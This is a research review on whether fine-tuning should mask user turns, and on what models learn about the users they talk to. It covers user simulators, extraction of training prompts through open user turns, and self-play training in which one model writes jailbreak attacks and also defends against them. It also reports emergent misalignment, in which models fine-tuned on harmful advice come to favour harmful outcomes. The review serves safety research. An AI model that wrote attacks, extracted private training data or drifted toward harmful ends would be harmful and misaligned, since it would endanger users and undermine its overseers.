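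The models trained with refusals rejected far more unsafe requests than those trained without them. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on refusals paired with their requests, but they needed more examples. They also had no marked tendency to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. Even without fine-tuning, base models behaved similarly when the prompt contained four sample responses, one of them a refusal. GPT-4 rated their answers about as highly as when the samples included the requests.

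Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to refuse harmful requests without any loss on them, and even without any in the fine-tuning data. This counts against the idea that a model has to practise writing a request to recognise it, but only during fine-tuning. The base models had already been pretrained with loss on all their text, which presumably included many questions and demands from web forums. Response tuning relies on whatever ability to recognise requests the models gained from that pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a base model pretrained with harmful requests masked would have recognised them as well.

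The refusals in this experiment also explained the safety rule behind them. A reply that declines to help with breaking into accounts makes the request fairly clear. Bare refusals might teach much less about the request. Hewitt and colleagues' check on restatements doesn't settle this, because it concerned ordinary responses.

An and colleagues used response tuning to find out what base models already know, and they don't recommend it for building assistants. On a test of detailed instructions, the response-tuned version of Llama 3.1 met 69 percent of the individual requirements, while the version trained on instruction-response pairs met 77 percent. For refusal dialogues, masking the loss on the request seems better than response tuning, because the model still sees the request.

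### Whether a missing mask is a mistake

Researchers who fine-tune models for alignment experiments often regard training on the user's turns as simply a mistake, and a common one, because they don't want the model to write requests. Some report that masking everything except the assistant's turns makes it easier to instil an unusual behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities, most noticeably when system prompts are long. This may be partly because such experiments often train only a small set of added weights, and repeated text can easily use up the capacity of those weights. The same system prompt may appear in hundreds of transcripts, and without a mask the model memorises it.

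In one second-hand story, a company fine-tuned a customer-service model in 2021 without masking the users' messages. During a demonstration for a potential customer, the model made a crude sexual remark, and its developer found that a user had once said this to it. This is the failure people fear from loss on the user's side, in which the assistant repeats what a user wrote. But the story is only an anecdote, and nobody trained the same model with a mask to see whether the remark would disappear. A 2021 model with little other safety training may also have been unusually prone to such failures.

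One objection to masking the prompt is that predicting what users say might improve the model, since training on related side tasks often does, and pretraining itself depends on this. The results from prompt-only training and the gains from moderate prompt weights give this objection some support. Some people who advise masking accept much of it. They think the main danger is in research, and would be mildly surprised if a missing mask often caused strange behaviour in ordinary commercial models.

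The distinction makes sense because a company mostly cares whether its assistant works, and a little extra training on user text may be harmless or even helpful. A researcher wants to know which part of the training changed the model's behaviour, and loss on the user's turns adds a second possible cause. The pretraining experiments with refusal dialogues have the same problem.

Some recent fine-tuning work masks some assistant turns as well as the user's turns. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots with invented biographies, computes the loss only on the final turn for every fine-tuned model in its main experiments. For the version of Mellum 2 that reasons before answering, *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes splitting each conversation into up to five training examples, each with a different assistant turn as its target. This gets more training out of the same conversations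 without adding loss on the user's turns.

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an exception to the custom of masking prompts. Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. These hidden tokens are also called masked, but here the term means that the model has to predict them, the reverse of its meaning in a loss mask. Fine-tuning for these models has usually hidden only tokens in the response. The paper presents iLLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers hid tokens in the prompts as well, just as in pretraining. They fine-tuned it on about 25 billion tokens and went through them 12 times, a far larger scale than in the studies above.

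Prompt loss trains such a model to reconstruct a prompt from the response that follows it, which a left-to-right model doesn't learn directly. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that training only on responses never teaches this, although the architecture would allow it. If the data included refusal dialogues and their prompts counted toward the loss, the model would be trained to reconstruct harmful requests from refusals. In principle, someone could then give it the refusal from the invented dialogue and have it fill in ways of asking for access to a former partner's e-mail.

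## Prompts that make the model speak as the user

The fine-tuning studies judged models almost entirely by their answers. To find out what a model has learned about users, researchers have to make it write the user's turn. They can do this in three ways, which measure different things.

Most commonly, a researcher tells a chat model to play a user, such as one who wants to book a flight, and treats its reply as the user's message. The model writes this message in the assistant's turn, where fine-tuning taught it to be helpful. The result depends heavily on how well the model can play a role, and may reveal little about what it learned from the user turns in its training data.

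A researcher can instead end the input with the user's role label, without instructing the model to play the user. The model then writes the user's turn by predicting what usually follows that label, which is what loss on user turns trains it to do.

A model can also run on past its own answer. It fails to stop, writes the next user label itself and continues as the user. The base LLaMA 2 that Hewitt and colleagues tested did something similar when it followed a request for one recipe with a request for another. After a request $u_1$ and a refusal $a_1$, the probability of running on into a particular message $u_2$ is

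$$p(\text{user label}\mid u_1,a_1)\;\times\;p(u_2\mid u_1,a_1,\text{user label})$$

A prompt that ends with an open user turn already contains the user label, so only the probability of the text after the label matters. Chat fine-tuning teaches a model to stop after its answer. This makes the model less likely to write the label itself, but may barely change what it would write after one. A model that never continues into the user's turn can therefore still have learned a great deal about what users write.

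### Training a model to be the user

Naous and colleagues compared assistants instructed to speak as the user with models they had trained on real user turns. The training data came from 343,951 English conversations in WildChat. A conversation with $K$ user turns gave $K+1$ examples, one for each turn and a final one whose correct output was a special token that ends the conversation, for a total of about 1.05 million examples.

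They then measured perplexity on the user turns in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. Each model predicted the turns with and without a short summary of what the user wanted:

| Model | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on user turns | 14.92 | 7.42 |

With the summary, UserLM-8b gave the correct token a typical probability of about 13 percent, while the assistant and the base model gave it 2 to 3 percent. The assistant predicted user turns better than the base model, but perhaps only because it had been trained on the chat format. Most of its advantage disappeared once both models had the summary.

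The base model was nevertheless the better starting point. User models that Naous and colleagues built from assistants with one and eight billion parameters reached perplexities of 18.45 and 27.25, while those built from base models reached 10.33 and 7.42 (lower is better). The researchers suspect that assistant training, which relies heavily on synthetic text, moves a model away from the way people write. They describe base models as neutral, so that later training can turn them into either a user or an assistant. If so, a base model pretrained with loss on harmful requests would be a better foundation for a simulated attacker than the assistant a developer later makes from it.

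The instructed assistants also had trouble staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, which someone who needed help wouldn't have. GPT-4o stayed in role in only 39 percent of these conversations, compared with 80 percent for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 94 percent for UserLM-8b.

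When the assistant suggested doing something else, UserLM-8b kept to its original aim 95 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues argue that a user needs some stubbornness, while assistant training rewards going along with the other speaker. An assistant model told to play the user is therefore likely to understate how hard a real person would push after a refusal. However, the questions in this test were harmless, and the assistant had said it did not know the answer instead of refusing.

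In tests by Naous and colleagues, being a better assistant didn't reliably make a model better at simulating users, and it made models clearly worse at staying in role. This is a weaker result than their abstract's claim that better assistants make worse simulators. They compared a larger and a smaller assistant from each of two model families on six measures. In their results table, the larger one did better on three of the six in both families, although two of these wins for Llama were tiny.

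The assistant also solved fewer tasks when the simulated user was more realistic. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6 percent of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself, left out details and added extra demands. This difference is a good reason to train models on user turns deliberately.

Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may produce toxic language more readily than an assistant would, because its base model probably had no safety training. Its text is also hard to recognise as machine-written. A detector gave it an average score of 80 percent for being human-written, compared with 90 percent for real users and at most about 3 percent for the instructed assistants. The researchers call for better detectors but didn't measure how often the model writes harmful requests.

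### Slipping out of the role

Language models often fail to stay in character when they talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with different roles and goals, mostly in commercial settings. Agents often abandoned their role and mirrored their partner, up to 70 percent of the time depending on the model and setting. Reasoning models did so in 32.8 percent of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help. The problem tended to appear after seven or more turns. Requiring structured responses reduced it to 9 percent.

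*SPASM* (2026), which describes a system for generating conversations between simulated people, offers three unconfirmed hypotheses about the cause, including mismatched role labels and feedback. The labels in a shared transcript may not match an agent's position in the conversation, so the agent treats its partner's messages as text it should continue. Feedback can then make small slips grow, because each one becomes part of the transcript that both agents read. The system addresses the label problem by rewriting the transcript for each agent so that its messages always appear as its own.

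Mirroring shows that traits can pass from one speaker to the other within a conversation. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the agents copied words from the conversation rather than reproducing habits learned from a training set. A useful test would be to compare an assistant pretrained with loss on hostile requests to one pretrained with those requests masked. The first might mirror a hostile user more readily.

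Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, examined models' hidden states to find out why models instructed to play the user behave like assistants. They had Qwen 3.5, a chat model with nine billion parameters, reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average hidden state for the assistant's reflections from the average for the user's. Because each pair of reflections covered the same conversation, the topic largely cancelled out, leaving a direction that represents the user's role.

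They also computed directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed away from the user direction, though only modestly, especially those for being accommodating, rational and cooperative. The team then added the user direction to the model's hidden states while it wrote requests, without telling it to act as a user. In the layer where this worked well, a rating of how user-like the requests were rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Subtracting the direction lowered the rating to 1.05.

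This is good evidence that the chat model represents the two roles differently and that the difference affects what it writes. But the direction comes from an assistant's reflections on users, so it may capture the assistant's idea of a user more than what the model learned by predicting user turns.

Acting more like a user made the model predict more early departures, so it didn't simply become more persistent. Jeong and colleagues gave it real conversations and had it predict when the user would leave. With the strongest push toward the user's role, it predicted an early departure in 67 percent of the conversations, up from 48 percent. Its timing was seldom right, and at that strength its predictions were often far too early. Still, real users do give up, and a model that learned from them might leave the conversation after a refusal instead of arguing.

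### An open turn and no instructions

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) produced training data by giving two Llama 3 assistants only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The models wrote a message, which the researchers then had them answer. Repeating this produced four million pairs of requests and answers without any example questions. More than half of the requests in the larger model's set were for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

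The requests were good enough to train on. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 3 8B on this data, the resulting model did about as well on some tasks as the official assistant version, which its developer had trained on more than 10 million examples.

Developers usually mask the user's turn in fine-tuning, so the requests don't count toward the loss. Xu and colleagues note that these prompts work even then, which is surprising. They suggest that the model keeps an implicit memory of the kinds of requests it has read, but leave the question to future research.

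Any of several more ordinary causes would also let a model write plausible requests without having memorized the masked user turns. Pretraining data contains a vast number of questions and demands, and the label in Llama 3's format contains the ordinary word "user", which appeared many times in the training data before fine-tuning. Developers also increasingly include instruction data in earlier stages of training, where the loss usually covers every token. Some may not mask user turns in fine-tuning at all.

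Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, examined how closely such output matches the training data. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. They then compared each sample with about 939,000 fine-tuning examples, using a model that scores similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. Many samples were close copies with a few numbers or words changed. They estimate that comparing the text character by character would have missed at least nine tenths of these matches.

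Starting samples with the user label modestly increased their similarity to the fine-tuning data. Their average similarity to the closest fine-tuning example was 0.892, compared with 0.857 for samples that began with only the token that separates documents. These scores cover the question and answer together, so they don't measure how closely the user's side alone matched. The label probably makes the model more likely to produce text like its fine-tuning data because the label rarely appeared elsewhere in training.

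Barbero and colleagues found that a model was much more likely to reproduce a fine-tuning example if similar text had appeared in earlier training. Pretraining on refusal dialogues, which contain harmful requests, may therefore make similar requests used in later fine-tuning easier to extract.

### Learning a prompt from its answers

The most direct evidence that a model can learn requests it wasn't trained to write comes from reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective doesn't reward the model for predicting the question.

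Barbero and colleagues nevertheless got Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way, to reproduce some of its training questions word for word. They also compared the probabilities that it and its base model, Qwen 2.5, gave to those questions. Many questions had become more likely, and the probability of some had risen from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

That is a millionfold increase, but the change per token is modest, and the questions were still far from certain to appear. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the loss on a 40-token question would have fallen by about 0.35 nats per token.

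Barbero and colleagues don't know what caused the increase, but one of their examples suggests a possible explanation. The model's solution to a polynomial division problem begins by restating the whole problem, so training that makes this solution more likely also trains the model to write the question, though in its own turn. Similarly, a speaker mask on refusal dialogues doesn't stop the model from learning to write the request when a refusal repeats it.

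These results seem to conflict with those of Chatterjee and colleagues, who found that training only on responses lowered the probability the model assigned to prompts. The two teams used different training methods and prompts, and mathematical solutions repeat the question more than ordinary chat replies do. Either way, masking the user's turn doesn't stop training from changing the model's predictions there.

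*Beyond the Assistant Turn* tests this more clearly. Its researchers fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on about 5,000 mathematics conversations, aiming to improve only the assistant's side. They then had it answer questions from other datasets and continue under the user's label. On two benchmarks, 1 to 2 percent of these user turns responded sensibly to the answer before the training, and 46 to 48 percent did afterwards. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 63 to 40 percent. The researchers call the study preliminary.

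If a small model can learn to write sensible user follow-ups from training that masks the user's turns, a model could also learn to write harmful ones this way. The assistant's refusals contain clues about what people ask for and how they argue, especially when the assistant responds directly to a pretext. Masking the user's turns should greatly reduce what the model learns about writing such messages, but probably won't eliminate it.

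### How sampling hides the user

The main experiment in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* covered 11 open models with up to 397 billion parameters. The models seldom wrote a believable user when they always chose the most likely next token. Instead, Qwen models usually repeated the original question, OpenAI's gpt-oss models copied the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes as if it were still the assistant.

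More random sampling increased the share of sensible follow-ups from one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. At a temperature of 1, where the model picks tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them, the share rose from 0 to 22 percent on school mathematics and from 1.5 to 36 percent on a set of difficult science questions. The model had learned to write these messages, but they were not its most likely output.

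The follow-ups also depended on the content of the answer. When the researchers cut off the end of GLM-4.7's answers to the mathematics problems, the share of sensible follow-ups rose from 1 to 55 percent, often because the simulated user asked for the rest. A refusal also leaves the user without something they wanted, so it may draw out more of what the model has learned about users than a complete answer does, though none of the tests used refusals.

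Someone who checks a model for harmful user turns should therefore sample many times. If the model writes such a turn with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an output has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each sample, a test needs about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A test that takes only the most likely continuation could miss it, however many conversations it covers.

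### How often the requests are harmful

No one appears to have measured how often a model writes harmful or manipulative requests after pretraining on refusal dialogues. The nearest figure comes from Magpie, where Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over their generated data and found that less than 1 percent might contain a harmful request or answer.

A rate just under 1 percent would still amount to nearly 40,000 of the four million pairs. But it is low enough to suggest that a finished assistant with an open user turn mostly writes ordinary questions. The figure can't show what masking would do, because the fine-tuning data behind Llama 3 is private and nobody trained a second version with a different loss. It also doesn't measure manipulation after a refusal, which requires a longer conversation. When Xu and colleagues extended their method to several turns, the models sometimes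 stopped writing as the user, and the smaller one did so more often.

Asking an assistant directly for harmful requests can make it look less capable than it is. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 to help write a safety test. For two categories, drugs and disinformation, a plain description of the topic produced some requests that were too mild or too vague to use. The researchers reviewed and edited the results by hand. An assistant may write weak requests because it lacks the knowledge to write better ones, because its safety training discourages stronger ones, or because the instructions were unclear. An open user turn partly avoids the last two problems, although safety training can affect the model's predictions there too.

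For a direct measurement, researchers would give a model a conversation that ends in a refusal and have it write the user's next turn many times. They would sort the results into those that accept the refusal, change the subject, repeat the request or try to manipulate the assistant. Comparing two models that differ only in whether pretraining masked the user's turns would show what the mask changes. Researchers would need to test both the base models and the finished assistants, since fine-tuning could hide or remove a difference.

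### Requests as test material

Safety researchers need harmful requests, and models already write many of them. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, came partly from a model without safety training. In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025), a model starts from ten examples and writes safety-related requests, each with a good answer and a harmful one. The researchers kept 16,020 of these sets and used them as training data to make models safer.

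Longer tests need a simulated user who can respond to what the assistant says. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated users a personality and a hidden adversarial goal. To choose a model to play the user, its developers compared six in ten scenarios each. Five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rated how realistic the users seemed. The developers then used the same simulator for every assistant they tested, so that differences in the results wouldn't come from the simulator.

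Losing these uses is a real drawback of masking. A model that has learned little about how people press for harmful help will simulate attackers poorly, and an assistant that passes a test against weak attackers may fail with real ones. But a developer can train a separate simulator, as Naous and colleagues did, and keep it apart from the assistant, so the deployed model doesn't need to learn the user's part.

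### One model as attacker and defender

Some safety training deliberately teaches one model both to write harmful requests and to respond to them safely, which makes it the strongest available test of whether skill at writing such requests weakens refusal. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model rewrite requests as an attacker and then answer them as a defender. A separate classifier judged each exchange. The attacker earned a reward when the defender gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request, and the defender earned one for avoiding both.

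The researchers justify the game with a short proof. Suppose safe answers score zero or more, harmful ones score below zero, and a refusal scores zero. The two players are at equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some request led the defender to give a harmful answer, the attacker would choose that request, and the defender would then do better by refusing. So at equilibrium, every answer is safe.

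Real training doesn't reach this equilibrium exactly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that each player can change independently. When both share one set of weights, an update that improves the attacker might make the defender worse, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

The experiments are more informative. The team trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest, they compared the game with training only as the defender against a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also received some ordinary instruction training to preserve their conversational ability. The first four rows show attack success rates on harmful requests that try to get past refusals, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless questions:

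| Test | Original model | Defender only | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless questions answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The model that had learned to attack was at least as safe as the one that had only learned to defend, except on DAN, where the difference was negligible. It did this without refusing everything. The other models also became safer overall, although Llama 3.1 got somewhat worse at following instructions.

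The classifier that supplied the rewards also scored some of these tests, so the models could have learned to score well on it without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with a different classifier and by using separate judges for automated attacks, and the gains remained.

This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to write harmful requests must damage refusal, but it doesn't show that sharing the weights helps. The model that played both roles also faced new attacks throughout training, while the defender-only model had a fixed set. Those new attacks could explain the whole improvement, and could even mask a small loss in refusal from learning to write attacks. Separating the two effects would require training a defender on the same stream of attacks, written by a different model.

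One sign that the roles interfere is that Liu and colleagues had to scale the rewards for each role separately, which they describe as critical for one model to learn from opposite goals. Ordinary pretraining makes no such adjustment, but its objective doesn't set the roles against each other. The loss on a refusal dialogue rewards accurate prediction of both speakers, and a model can get better at predicting one without getting worse at predicting the other.

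Two further differences limit the comparison with pretraining. An instruction tells the attacker in this game which part to play, so it learns to attack when asked rather than whenever a user's label appears. The defender also gets direct feedback whenever an attack succeeds. In a refusal dialogue, the assistant always refuses, and the model gets no feedback on whether a request it has learned to write would work on it.

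*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) similarly trains one model for both attack and defence, with opposite rewards for the two roles. A setting in its objective controls how much each role counts, much like a fractional loss weight on the user's turn in pretraining.

Other developers use a separate model as the attacker, so the defender can train against a skilled opponent without being taught to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained against a varied group of defenders. The attacker starts as a model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender starts as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. Defenders became more robust to attacks that were not part of their training.

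Training against a more skilled attacker seems to make the defender safer. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which also trains the two roles together, replaced an attacker that had some training with an untrained one. The defender was then noticeably less safe on two tests, while its helpfulness hardly changed. The more skilled attacker improved the defender through the requests it wrote. A refusal dialogue can provide that benefit even with the request masked, because the model still reads it.

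Self-play also makes the finished assistant good at writing attacks. Liu and colleagues found that their self-play model wrote more varied attacks than a model trained only to attack, and they warn that people could use such attacks against less secure systems. The safety scores in the table don't reflect this risk because they measure only how the model answers.

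## How assistant training changes the user a model predicts

Developers who make one model play both attacker and defender train both roles on purpose, while ordinary assistant training targets only the assistant role. If role labels kept what a model learns about each speaker separate, training on the assistant's replies would not change the model's predictions about users. Researchers tested this and found that the predictions had changed in most of the assistant models they tried.

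### A coin flip in the user's turn

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test that needs only one word from the model. In the example, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model should do. The task is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program that works out how much poison in a city's water supply would do the most harm if it lands tails. The user announces the flip, and the prompt stops just before the result.

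The next word is part of the user's turn, and nothing in the prompt favours heads or tails. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant model made by Anthropic, continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Marks and colleagues then built 50 prompts from five tasks that the model tends to choose and five that it tends to avoid, swapping heads and tails for each pair. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1. The assistant model gave much more probability to the outcomes that led to its preferred tasks, while the base model it was trained from usually stayed near 50 percent.

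They saw something similar outside dialogue. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no role labels, it always changed the subject. This test is more relevant to the worry about harmful requests than the coin flip, because the model had to continue a harmful text. The result suggests that assistant training can make a model less likely to write some extremely harmful material in any voice.

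Marks and colleagues say that, outside dialogues, assistant models usually continue text much as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a code notebook and continued the file.

### Testing open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on 13 pairs of base and assistant models to find out whether the bias was limited to one company's model. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nguyen matched each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote four versions of each combination, varying which task came first and which went with heads, for a total of 400 prompts.

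After rescaling the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1, Nguyen calculated

$$\text{bias} = \text{average of }\bigl[P(\text{harmless outcome}) - P(\text{harmful outcome})\bigr]$$

A model that gives heads and tails equal probability scores 0, and one that always gives the harmless outcome a probability of 100 percent scores 1. Averaging the scores over the four versions cancels out biases that don't depend on the tasks. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 60 percent scores +0.2 when heads leads to the harmless task and −0.2 when heads leads to the harmful one, so its average is 0.

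Base models stayed near zero at every size, except for a mild bias in the largest Qwen model. Most assistant models leaned toward the harmless task, some of them heavily:

| Assistant model | Bias | Average probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% |
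| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% |

Nguyen reports that the bias grows with model size within each family, with the exception of Gemma 3 4B, which leaned slightly toward the harmful task. Nguyen could reproduce this result but not explain it. In the table, however, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also has a larger bias than the 32-billion-parameter one.

The assistant models received each prompt both as plain text and in their chat format with the user's turn left open. Neither version consistently produced the stronger bias, so the chat format's special tokens can't be the main cause. This makes the result more relevant to pretraining, where refusal dialogues may label their speakers with ordinary words.

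### Whether the assistant's preferences explain it

If the bias comes from the assistant's preferences, it should be largest for the tasks the assistant is least inclined to perform. Nguyen checked this by asking the six models in the table which task in each pair they would prefer to perform, this time having them answer in the assistant's turn. The models favoured the harmless task in all 1,200 cases, so Nguyen compared how strongly they favoured it.

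The harmful tasks that a model most strongly rejected as the assistant also tended to produce the largest bias in the user's turn. Across the six models, the correlation was 0.62 when Nguyen averaged the results for each harmful task and 0.46 when comparing individual pairs. It was positive in every model. Within a single model, the correlation between task averages uses only ten harmful tasks, and it was statistically significant in just two of the six models. The correlation across individual pairs was significant in five models and borderline in the sixth.

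These correlations support a link with the assistant's preferences but don't prove causation. The severity of a task could drive both measurements. An assistant rejects a plan to poison a city more strongly than a tasteless blog post, and a model might also avoid any text that leads toward mass murder, whoever is speaking. The rarity of such requests on the web is a less convincing explanation, because the base models also learned from web text and mostly treated the coin as fair.

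### When the bias appears

The developers of OLMo 3 publish copies of their models from each stage of training, so Nguyen could look for the point where the bias begins. After pretraining, the models go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning.

On the plain-text prompts, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct had a bias of +0.10 after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning left the bias about the same, DPO raised it to +0.40, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In the chat format, reinforcement learning raised the bias further.

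It is striking that the jump came at DPO, because the DPO loss gives the model no direct reason to predict users differently. It compares a better answer $a^+$ with a worse answer $a^-$ to the same request $u$, and the probability of the request cancels out:

$$\log p(u,a^+)-\log p(u,a^-)=\log p(a^+\mid u)-\log p(a^-\mid u)$$

A loss mask on the request would therefore not affect this comparison. DPO can change the user's turn that the model predicts only because the same weights produce both roles.

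OLMo 3 Think, a version trained to reason before answering, went through the same sequence of stages but didn't acquire the bias at any of them. Nguyen attributes this to different DPO data. The Instruct model was trained on rankings of chat answers, which cover how an assistant should behave, while the Think model was trained on comparisons between a strong reasoner's work and a weak one's. This is plausible, but Nguyen didn't swap the data between the two models, so another difference could be responsible.

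The base model may also be less neutral than its output suggests. Nguyen used the logit lens, which turns the hidden states of earlier layers into predictions as if they came from the last layer. In the base version of OLMo, before any assistant training, the bias reached +0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the network, and the final layers then reduced it to +0.10. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this internal bias in the user's turn, though the output hardly changed. DPO then created a larger internal bias that peaked at about +0.60.

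Another trait also spread across roles during assistant training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when it spreads it over many. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B read answers to 20 prompts, some written by itself and some by four other models. Its entropy was lower on its own answers, even when the researchers put them in the user's turn or removed the labels. The gap was widest in the assistant's turn, and the base model showed almost none.

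Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 3 32B more certain (lower entropy) when reading its own text than when reading other models' text, but only in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn, the model was less certain when reading its own text. DPO extended the effect to the user's turn and to unlabelled text, and reinforcement learning increased it. G. and Lindsey interpret the lower entropy as a sign that models implicitly recognise their own writing. The effect might instead build on itself, since predictable text makes a model more confident about what follows.

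Nguyen cites a third study with a similar pattern, in which OLMo models could not report on concepts inserted into their activations until they had gone through DPO. The agreement is encouraging, but all three comparisons of training stages used OLMo models, so the pattern may reflect one developer's methods more than DPO in general.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, assistant training also changed the user turns that a small Qwen model wrote. Fine-tuning led the model to write sensible user follow-ups but made it worse at mathematics, so the new behaviour might have been a side effect of the damage. A second version, trained by reinforcement learning to collaborate better, is evidence against this, because its share of sensible follow-ups rose from 1 or 2 percent to between 9 and 10 percent while its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 63 to 67 percent.

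### Bad advice and the predicted user

Fine-tuning on harmful answers can push the user's turn in the opposite direction. A model trained to give harmful answers on one subject starts to behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nguyen tested models like this that other researchers had made by training adapters (small sets of added weights) on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice. The training covered only the assistant's turns, and the users in the data made ordinary, harmless requests.

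In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and finance adapters reversed the bias, from +0.078 to −0.14 and −0.17. With the finance adapter, the model gave the harmful outcome an average probability of about 58 percent. The medical adapter brought the bias to −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and finance adapters reduced the bias from +0.62 to about +0.11, and much smaller adapters still reduced it to between +0.28 and +0.30. The bias changed least in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

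This is the clearest evidence in the study that training on one role affects predictions about the other. Each comparison starts from the same finished model, and nothing in the added training suggested that users want harmful things. The bias in the original assistants is harder to trace, because their developers may not have masked every user turn and don't always publish their training data.

Nguyen also considers whether the original bias could reflect what assistants learned about users from their training data. Safety data contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should predict more harm, but the original bias is toward predicting less.

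That argument suggests two opposing influences on a model pretrained with refusal dialogues. Training with loss on the requests would make the model predict harmful users more often, and later assistant training might make it predict them less often. The finished assistant could therefore look much the same whether or not pretraining masked the requests, but the difference might return if someone fine-tuned it on harmful answers. Nobody has tested this combination. Nguyen's adapters don't show whether the difference would return, because the models' developers haven't said how they treated such dialogues in pretraining.

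The coin flip is also an indirect measure of what a simulated user would ask for. The prompt already contains both tasks, so the model only has to choose between two words. A model that strongly favours the harmless outcome might still write a harmful request when given an empty user turn. All 400 prompts are artificial and reuse the same 20 tasks. The study is a single-author preprint, and no one has yet reported independently replicating its results on open models.

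### A character that spreads or a biased predictor

Nguyen offers two readings of the results. In the first, the model is still a general text predictor that can play many characters, but the assistant's traits have spread beyond the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. In the second, training has changed the predictor itself, so that a preference for harmless outcomes affects everything it writes and is no longer tied to one character.

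Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to expect events to turn out as the assistant would like. It could then predict a lucky coin flip without any change in the user's character. They think the coin-flip results count against the idea that an assistant model only predicts text, but do little to decide between the other explanations.

Nguyen's results don't distinguish between the two readings either. Even the success of the smallest adapters fits both, since a single adjustment could alter a character's influence or bias the predictor. Nguyen suggests testing models trained to have other personalities. If the bias followed each new character's preferences, the first reading would become more likely. A coin flip between people who are neither the user nor the assistant would be another useful test.

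The difference between the two readings matters for refusal dialogues because it affects how easily the requester's traits could spread to the assistant. On the first reading, a character probably needs a consistent voice and a great deal of training to spread. The assistant has both, while harmful requests come from many different people, most of whom appear only once. The requester therefore seems less likely to influence the assistant than the assistant is to influence the user. On the second reading, training shifts the whole predictor, so every harmful request that counts toward the loss could contribute a little, but so could all the other harmful text in the corpus. These are inferences from the two readings, not experimental results.

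### From the user back to the assistant

The case for masking depends partly on whether training on harmful user turns changes how a model behaves as the assistant. Apparently no one has tested this by training a model only on harmful user turns and then measuring its behavior as the assistant. Chatterjee and colleagues trained on prompts alone, but their prompts were harmless. Liu and colleagues trained both roles together in their self-play experiments, so their results can't isolate the effect of writing harmful requests.

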